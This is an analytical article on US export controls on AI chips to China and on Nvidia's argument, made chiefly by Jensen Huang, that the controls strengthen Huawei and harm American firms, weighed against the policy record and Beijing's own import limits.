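# Nvidia's argument that AI chip export controls backfire on the United States

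## What do the US controls restrict, and how have they changed?

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before they sell the most capable AI chips to China, and it almost always refuses licences for the very best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has long opposed them. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, complained for years that the controls would nurture Chinese competitors and freeze US companies out of China, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*. The rules have changed roughly once a year, and the changes have sometimes loosened them.

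### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying them by other numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator does many thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary computer processor does only a few. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip it first sold for video games. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, sells the competing Ascend chips.

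Training a model means finding good values for its weights. The chips run the model on huge quantities of text or images, measure its errors, adjust every weight slightly, and repeat. For a leading model, this can take tens of thousands of linked chips weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less work per request, but a popular service handles billions of requests. "Compute" usually means the total processing capacity available for training and inference, which is roughly the number of chips times the performance of each.

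That performance depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed. A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4,800 gigabytes a second can read them about 69 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 69 fragments a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. (A chip serving many users together can use each reading for all of them, but it still has to do the reading.) This is why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

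Two Nvidia chips that recur in the dispute, the H200 and the H20, show the difference. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy US rules for China, has about a seventh of the H200's arithmetic speed, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with the H200's 4,800. This makes it poor for training but quite good for inference.

### Chips, and the machines that make chips

The United States has chip controls, which limit what Chinese customers can buy, and equipment controls, which limit what Chinese factories can make by restricting sales of the machines that print, etch and test advanced chips. Nvidia objects only to the chip controls.

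The US controls on advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment both date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced them in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Under the equipment controls, BIS began to require licences for goods bound for Chinese factories that made logic chips (the kind that do arithmetic) at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, working memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with 128 or more layers. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. BIS would review applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. The rule also stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without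 a licence.

The equipment restrictions took effect immediately, and the chip restrictions followed two weeks later. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it moved quickly because a six-month delay would have given Chinese factories time to buy the key machines and let others stockpile supercomputer parts.

Nvidia's case against the chip controls depends heavily on how well the equipment controls work. A ban on Nvidia's chips mostly hands customers to Huawei if Chinese factories can make good accelerators in large numbers, but it leaves Chinese developers short of compute if the factories cannot. The equipment controls also depend on allied governments, because Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the most important machines. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*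 (2026), bills before the US Senate would compel those two countries to match US restrictions, which suggests that American lawmakers still see gaps.

### From the first rule to the H20

In the months before October 2022, BIS had already restricted sales of particular chips by particular companies. The October rule replaced those restrictions with a general test. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, met both thresholds, with a score of about 4,990 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 far exceeded them.

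Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would have missed most of them. BIS therefore extended its jurisdiction to certain chips made abroad with US technology.

The 2022 test covered only chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and link speed, so Nvidia slowed the links, left processing performance largely unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed from the test. A performance score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough by itself to trigger the licence requirement, and lower thresholds applied to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. BIS also extended the licence requirements to more countries, and companies with a parent in China faced a presumption of denial wherever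 they were buying. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and fell below the new thresholds.

In December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. This affects Huawei more than Nvidia, because Huawei needs the memory for its own accelerators. In January 2025, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing scheme that also covered the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

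In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Until then the chip, which was designed to stay within the limits on arithmetic performance, had been exempt. Nvidia told investors that the order covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, the features that made it useful for inference.

The administration reversed course after about three months, signalling in July 2025 that it would let H20 sales go ahead. In August it emerged that the government wanted 15% of the revenue in return. Gordon reported that, according to Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, officials had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation. The company warned shareholders that the payment might expose it to lawsuits. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers that quarter, and Chinese officials were by then urging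 local firms not to buy them.

### The H200 opening

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, this time for a 25% share of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession than the H20, because the H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, more than three times the 2023 rule's threshold.

The formal rule, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved qualifying chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that they score below 21,000 TPP and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those ceilings fit neatly over the H200 and its rival from AMD, the MI325X, and exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. An exporter must meet a good many conditions before BIS will even consider the application on its merits:

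- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau come to no more than half the quantity shipped to US customers.
- An independent laboratory, based in the United States and with no financial stake in the sale, tests samples from each shipment on American soil.
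- The buyer screens its own users, keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and is not buying for a military purpose.

The rule relaxed the policy for chips shipped from the United States to users in China, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. On paper, a Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of importing an H200 to Shanghai than of installing one in Kuala Lumpur.

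Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent received permission for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000; both are on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have military backing. But in mid-July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as AsiaOne reported in *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China admitted the first batches of H200s in August under its own import licences, James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

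| Nvidia chip | What it is | US rules on sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Leading chips of 2020 and 2022 | Licence required since 2022; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 if they meet the H200 conditions |
| A800, H800 | Versions with slower links, for China | No licence needed until October 2023, then licence required |
| H20 | Version with much slower arithmetic, for China | No licence needed until April 2025, then licence required; government agreed to allow sales from summer 2025 |
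| H200 | Unweakened chip of the same generation as the H100 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| Blackwell | The generation after the H200 | Presumption of denial |

### Renting instead of buying

All these rules concerned the movement of hardware. A Chinese company could still legally use American chips by remote access, renting time over the internet on machines in a data centre abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it said so again in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

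An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes that route for big users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses for training. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among them. It also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

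Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to buyers or countries the rules forbid. Shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

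The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It may itself change, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it instead of BIS, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What the controls are supposed to achieve

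Judging whether the controls backfire requires knowing their aims as well as their thresholds. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military and human-rights reasons for them. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. Officials also had a broader goal. At a briefing that year, BIS tied the rules to the view of Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

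Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, became more central to the controls later. In the 2023 rule, the US government argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons and surveillance. The November 2026 rule is blunter and aims to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train any advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

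The H200 rule doesn't fit well with the other controls. Its conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", in the words of the Federal Register. That is much easier to achieve than keeping the US as far ahead as possible, and selling China several hundred thousand H200s could shrink the US lead without ending it.

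The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote in 2023 that it had sought "not to undercut U.S. technology leadership or unduly interfere with commercial trade". Nvidia's lost sales are therefore a cost that the government said it wanted to limit. The controls would backfire only if they left China with more AI capability, or the United States with a weaker technological position, than it would have had without them. This concern was raised from the beginning. In a public comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

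## What exactly does Nvidia argue?

Nvidia argues that China will have advanced AI whether or not it can buy American chips, so export controls mostly affect whose chips it uses. The company says the controls have given Huawei a protected home market, cost American companies billions of dollars and pushed Chinese developers towards Chinese software, while delaying Chinese AI little or not at all. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive when he testified to Congress in December 2026, has made most of this case in interviews, speeches and calls with investors.

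Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the argument most concisely on 28 May 2025, seven weeks after the US government stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 chip. He told investors on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally". By a platform he means chips together with the software that developers use to program them. Nvidia's programming software is called CUDA, and developers have used it to write and tune most of the world's AI software.

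### The argument in steps

Huang rarely sets out the steps in order. Pieced together from his remarks since 2025, and in its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. China already has, or can make, enough compute to train and run advanced AI models.
2. Chinese companies would buy a lot of Nvidia chips if they could, because the chips are better and easier to program. Without them, they buy from Huawei and other Chinese firms.
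3. Those purchases give Chinese chipmakers the money and scale to improve faster, and eventually to compete with Nvidia in other countries.
4. The purchases also move Chinese developers from CUDA to Chinese software. Many of the most popular open models, which anyone can download, come from China. If they run best on Chinese chips, they will help to sell those chips abroad.
5. American chip companies lose revenue that would have paid for research, and with it some of their lead.
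6. Permitted sales would add little to what Chinese AI can do, as long as US companies get the best chips first and get more of them.
7. American strength depends on leading in chips as well as in AI models.

Nvidia concludes that the controls leave the United States in a weaker position than if it sold China good chips and kept the best ones for itself.

The conclusion compares two policies, so it could be true even if the controls had slowed Chinese AI a little, as long as they harmed American companies more. Premises 1 and 6 alone would show only that the controls don't work. To conclude that they backfire, Huang must also show that they strengthen Chinese chipmakers, weaken American ones, or lead developers to change platforms.

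He says least in defence of premise 6, that permitted sales would add little to Chinese capability, but the argument fails without it. If several hundred thousand H200s let Chinese developers catch up with American ones, keeping the Chinese market would not be worth it, even if the other premises were all true.

Premise 7 is partly a judgement about what matters. Huang likes to describe AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In December 2025 he went through them one by one at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He put America generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in the best models, and China ahead in energy, construction speed and open models. If every layer matters, it is odd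 to sacrifice the chip layer for the model layer.

Not everyone agrees that the layers are comparable. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview of 15 April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on China for more than half an hour. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had held back from public release because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Patel argued that having more compute had let an American developer build such a model first, which gave American companies time to fix the holes. Anyone who thinks such models could decide a conflict will give the model layer far more weight than the others. Huang thought this was alarmism and asked why Patel was so fixated on one company's model.

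### What would have happened without the controls?

Each of Huang's four main claims compares the present with a world in which the United States had kept selling chips, but each depends on a different assumption about that world.

The controls handed the market to Huawei only if the Chinese government would otherwise have let its companies keep buying from Nvidia while it promoted domestic chips. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia was the first company in history to be "banned on both sides". Huawei would also have had to sell fewer chips with Nvidia in the market, which makes sense if Huawei has trouble finding customers. But if customers buy every Ascend chip its factories can make, Nvidia's return would add to China's total supply without reducing Huawei's sales.

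The cost to US firms depends on what else Nvidia could have done with the same factory capacity. The H20 had no market outside China, so the licence requirement led to a $4.5 billion write-down on inventory and purchase commitments. The loss is less clear for other chips. Huang told Patel that demand for AI hardware exceeded what the world's suppliers could make. If so, Nvidia can sell Microsoft the chips it can't sell Tencent, and lose little revenue. But Huang also said that such bottlenecks last two or three years at most. His claim about the cost to US firms is therefore strongest over the longer term, once Nvidia can make enough chips to serve China as well as everyone else.

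The size of the market at stake is a little unclear. On Nvidia's earnings call, Huang spoke of "the $50 billion China market" as something that already existed, while his finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company believed it would grow to nearly that size. Nvidia's lost sales hurt the United States only if the money would have paid for something the country needs. Huang argues that foreign sales fund the research that keeps American technology ahead.

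The software claim holds only if Chinese developers would have stayed with CUDA for years had Washington let them, even though Beijing wanted a domestic alternative. Patel was sceptical, pointing out that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for a long time, yet Chinese phone and car makers still came to dominate. Huang replied that people can switch car brands from one day to the next, but computing platforms are hard to leave. He cited x86 and Arm, the two designs behind most ordinary computer processors.

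Patel's better counterexample was Anthropic, which runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang said that this took a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East or the global south would prefer whatever ran best out of the box. That is plausible, but for Nvidia's argument to hold, switching must be hard enough that an early lead in developers lasts, yet easy enough that a few years without Nvidia's best chips leads half the world's AI developers to leave.

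The "half" also refers to different groups. On the earnings call, half of the world's AI researchers were "based" in China. At CSIS, half were "Chinese", and with Patel, half of AI developers were in China. A Chinese researcher at a laboratory in California can use American chips whatever the export rules are, so the rules risk driving only people who work in China away from CUDA.

Huang's evidence that the controls have failed to slow Chinese models is mostly that Chinese AI is doing well. At CSIS he recalled the prediction that China's AI industry would suffer a setback without the United States, and said that this "absolutely has not happened". But Chinese companies might have built even better models if they had been able to buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. Huang had just said that American models were about six months ahead, and a supporter of the controls could reasonably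 ask how much of that lead the controls had produced.

### How the case changed

Huang's criticism of the controls grew harsher over about a year, and then he became more careful. In May 2025, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, he called them a "failure". On Nvidia's earnings call a few days later, he said American policy had assumed that China couldn't make AI chips, and that this assumption was now "clearly wrong". But he was also reacting to a specific order, the H20 rule, which had ended Nvidia's sales of Hopper-generation chips in China. He said the company could not weaken those chips any further to comply.

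By the CSIS conversation on 3 December 2025, Jensen Huang was repeatedly saying that America had "conceded" the world's second-largest technology market. He predicted that China would now build a complete set of its own chips and software and export it, much as Huawei had done with 5G. Most of the damage in this version of the argument would occur in the future and in other countries, so it is harder to check, but the argument also depends less on Nvidia's sales in any one year.

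President Trump agreed to H200 sales later that month, but Huang kept making the complaint. He told Patel in April 2026 that the policy had "accelerated their chip industry" and made Chinese developers concentrate on domestic designs, though it was "not too late" to change course. That spring he also told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in an interview that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero and that giving up the market had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. He allowed that the policy might have "made sense at the time", which suggests that it outlived its usefulness, a milder criticism than calling it a failure.

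In prepared remarks for a closed-door House interview on 1 December 2026, Huang repeated the warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to build scale and spread its standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The article contrasted this with the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that America should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

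Two days later Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, offered three principles:

- The world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.
- America should get the most advanced chips first, and be able to get more of them than any other country.
- Open models matter to America's freedom to innovate.

The statement says that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. It doesn't mention Huawei or say that the controls have backfired. A supporter of strict controls could accept all three principles and add that the American technology should go to countries other than China.

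The senators wanted to talk about smuggling and Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rather than market share, so Huang's testimony doesn't show that he had changed his mind in 48 hours. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told Scott that he did believe smugglers were getting Nvidia-based computers into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), an idea he had joked about at CSIS a year earlier.

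For years Huang said he was certain that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, but he gave no such assurance when questioned in the House, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). His earlier assurance had supported Nvidia's premise that sales to China would do little harm.

### What Huang concedes

Huang doesn't argue for free trade in chips. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing," he told Patel, and he said repeatedly that the United States should have the best technology, have it first and have the most of it. At CSIS he said the government's first priority should be to keep sensitive technology from adversaries, and its second to make sure that American companies get the best chips before anyone else. He ranked Nvidia's ability to compete around the world third.

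This is fairly close to the H200 rule of January 2026, which also bars sales of the newest chips to China and limits how many older ones it can buy. Much of Huang's disagreement with Washington is therefore about which chips China should be able to buy, and how many.

He also agreed with Patel that it would not be good if a Chinese company reached Mythos-level abilities first, even on Nvidia hardware. He proposed keeping America ahead and talking to China about what AI should never be used for. When Patel asked him to acknowledge that extra compute for China was a potential downside, he answered by describing the potential downside of not selling.

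These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim that China already has all the compute it needs. Huang wants America to keep the best chips for itself, which implies that better chips, or more of them, make a difference to what a country can achieve.

### Can China have enough chips and still want Nvidia's?

Critics accuse Huang of a more general inconsistency. He says that Chinese companies have plenty of chips, so American sales would barely affect their AI, but also that those sales would determine which platform they use, with huge consequences for both countries. Patel asked him how Nvidia could beat Huawei in China because its chips were so much better if China would do the same things without them.

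"In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," Huang said. Patel replied that better chips meant more compute and therefore better models. Huang said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, and added, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

There is a good argument behind that flippant answer. Sales could affect the choice of platform much more than they affect total capability. Suppose a Chinese company wants the computing power of 100,000 H200s. By Patel's rough comparison, Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is a third to a half as good, so the company would need 200,000 to 300,000 of them. It would also need more electricity, which Huang says China has in abundance. It would pay more and perhaps finish later, but it could end up with a similar model. Its chip spending would have gone to Huawei instead of Nvidia, and its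 engineers would have learned Huawei's software. In this case, the two halves of Huang's position don't contradict each other.

The example works only if Huawei can deliver those 200,000 to 300,000 chips, and equivalent numbers to every other customer. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" and had plenty of processors and memory. Patel doubted this, because the equipment controls keep Chinese factories on older production methods. If he is right, China can't replace all the Nvidia chips it can't buy, and the controls reduce its compute.

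When compute is scarce, a Chinese company will buy every Nvidia and Huawei chip it can get, so each Nvidia sale adds to Chinese capability and takes little business from Huawei. When compute is plentiful, Nvidia's chips replace Huawei's and add little capability. Huang's position is consistent, but it depends on compute being plentiful. The 3.4 million American chips that Chinese companies requested suggest that it is scarce. Some of the buyers may have wanted chips that were easier to use rather than more compute, but this is unlikely to explain the whole number.

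If Huawei can't fill the gap, Huang's fallback argument is that extra compute matters less than people think. He told Patel that most advances in AI had come from better algorithms, and that China had already passed the threshold for the dangers Patel was worried about. Patel denied that there was a threshold. He said that more compute trains a better model and also runs more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Patel seems clearly right about the copies, since running them takes compute however good the algorithm is. Huang's boast that America has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else also suggests that he thinks more compute is worth having.

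Patel accepted that China might eventually out-manufacture everyone, but thought the next few years were critical. Huang's reconciliation could be false now but true in 2030, when Chinese factories may be able to replace whatever Nvidia doesn't sell. If so, the obvious policy would be to hold the chips back now and sell them later. Huang objects that Chinese companies will by then have built their own software and won't come back. That would justify selling now only if developers who left CUDA stayed away even when Nvidia returned with much better chips, which fits poorly with his confidence that Nvidia can win in China whenever governments let it compete.

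## Who closed the Chinese market to Nvidia, Washington or Beijing?

Both governments closed the market, at different times and for different chips. Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips in 2022 and the weakened H20 in April 2025. Since then it has twice agreed to let Nvidia sell older chips, but Beijing has let Chinese companies buy few of them. Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero was roughly right about direct sales for more than a year, but US controls explain only part of the fall.

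### What the percentages measure

In May 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he was saying it had fallen from 95% to zero. He didn't say whether he was counting chips or dollars, and the two can differ a lot when sellers charge different prices for chips of different speeds.

Independent estimates are lower than Huang's 95%. The research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and other reports put it nearer 70%. Huang could still be right, because his figure was for 2021, before the chip controls began. If all these figures are right, "95% to zero" combines two declines, one of 25 to 30 percentage points while Nvidia could still legally sell China weakened chips such as the A800 and H20, and a second, to zero, after the H20 order.

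Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to settle at about 8% in the coming years. It blamed US restrictions and the growth of Chinese suppliers, which it thought could eventually meet as much as 80% of demand. Huawei is the best known of these suppliers, and Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX are also improving their chips and software.

Huang's "zero" also covers only Nvidia's own sales to Chinese customers, not chips that smugglers bring in or that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's accounts can't show how many of its chips end up in China either, because the company assigns revenue to regions by where its direct customers have their headquarters. The end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else, as Nvidia (2026) warned in its filing for the quarter to July. If a Taiwanese company builds servers for a buyer in Shanghai, the chips count as Taiwanese revenue.

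### The H20: approval without orders

In July 2025, Washington said it would allow sales of the H20 to China again. If US controls had been the only obstacle, sales should then have recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

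Nvidia's revenue from H20s under the new licences was about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of the company's November 2025 filing. That is 2.5% of the low end of the estimate.

On the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". "Geopolitical issues" could refer to either government. Citing competition is unusual for Nvidia, because it implies that Chinese buyers could buy elsewhere. Kress was describing a shortage of orders, whereas the problem in the spring had been a shortage of licences.

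But Washington had made the H20 a risky purchase. After that year's reversals, a company that planned a data centre around H20s was relying on the US government not to change its policy again.

### How Beijing discouraged buyers

Before the H20 order, Chinese officials were already pressing companies to avoid Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead of the H20. The advice was not binding, and companies kept buying the H20. In December 2024, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, a week after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory.

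The pressure became much stronger in the summer of 2025, just as Washington was relenting:

- On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. It pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.
- In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.
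- In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Financial Times. The market regulator announced in the same week that it had reached a preliminary finding against Nvidia in the antitrust case.
- In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were stepping up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports.
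- In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to take out any foreign chips they had already installed.

Officials gave most of these instructions privately, so outsiders know about them mainly through journalists' unnamed sources and can't easily tell how binding each one was. Beijing could also relax them without announcing anything. The order to state-funded data centres probably matters most in the long run, because a data centre built around Huawei's chips will run on them for years, even if relations between the two governments improve.

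American officials may have provoked some of Beijing's resistance to Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This was a crude version of Nvidia's own case for selling to China, and it gave Beijing a strong reason not to buy. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found the remarks insulting and that regulators then moved to discourage H20 purchases.

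### The H200: who rationed it more?

The H200 is a better test than the H20 of who closed the market, because Beijing had more to lose by refusing it. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese chips have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, and the H200 is useful for training models, especially with Nvidia's software.

Beijing mostly refused the H200 anyway. In January 2026, in the week that the US rule on the chip took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents it was not permitted. Four months later, Kress told investors that Washington had approved licences but that Nvidia had "yet to generate any revenue". She said the company did not know "whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

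Huang described the same market quite differently in a CNBC interview that month. Zafar's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* reported the interview alongside Kress's remarks. Huang said that Nvidia had largely conceded China to Huawei and other local companies, and that they were doing well "because we've evacuated that market". His wording suggests that the Americans chose to leave, but by then Nvidia had American permission to sell the H200, and its finance chief was waiting for permission from China.

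This table compares how tightly the two governments rationed these chips. The first two rows come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. The others come from AsiaOne and cover only the H200.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' requests for US approval, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| US approvals in the same period | 879,000 |
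| Stockpile in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing was prepared to approve, according to a July 2026 report | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Chips that several large internet companies had each obtained | About 10,000 |

Washington approved about a quarter of the H200s that Chinese companies asked for. Beijing's reported limit was less than a quarter of the number Washington approved. Both governments held sales back, but the Chinese limit determined how many H200s arrived in 2026.

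Some of these figures are uncertain. The stockpile estimate comes from two unnamed people and the figure of 10,000 from one. The stockpile estimate is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales had included 600,000 H200s, each would have cost at most $4,000, about a third of the list price of a much weaker Nvidia card. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the H200s as sales to China, or the stockpile is smaller than the sources thought.

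The $2.4 billion came as a surprise, because Nvidia had told investors in August to assume no data-centre revenue from China that quarter. It was only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue, but four such quarters would bring in nearly $10 billion, about a fifth of the $50 billion Chinese market that Huang talked about in 2025.

There may not be four such quarters, because on 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had none in its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

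Beijing's import limits are one obvious explanation for the halt in H200 sales, since Nvidia had little reason to ship more chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong. But the United States had also issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had just set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, and Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned a week earlier. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", in a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Perhaps neither government ordered this latest closure, and Nvidia decided the business was no longer worth the trouble.

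The United States still refuses to license Blackwell chips for sale in China, so nobody knows whether Beijing would allow them in.

### What Chinese companies would buy

Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than either government allowed. Besides the 3.4 million chips in their requests to Washington, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, Reuters reported in October 2026. The card is much less powerful than the H200, but it complies with US export rules. If Nvidia delivers the full order, its share of the Chinese market will be well above zero. However, Beijing stopped companies from buying a similar card in 2025 and could do so again.

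The high prices of Nvidia servers in China also suggest that buyers cannot get Chinese chips that are equally good for their purposes. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

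The orders probably overstate what companies need. A buyer that expects two governments to cut its request has reason to ask for too much, and a high price shows that a chip is scarce, but not how many people would buy it at the normal price. Still, this evidence supports Huang's premise that Chinese companies would buy a lot from Nvidia if they could. It also means that Huawei makes some of its sales because buyers can't choose Nvidia. Zafar mentions reports that government pressure on buyers accounts for some of Huawei's growth.

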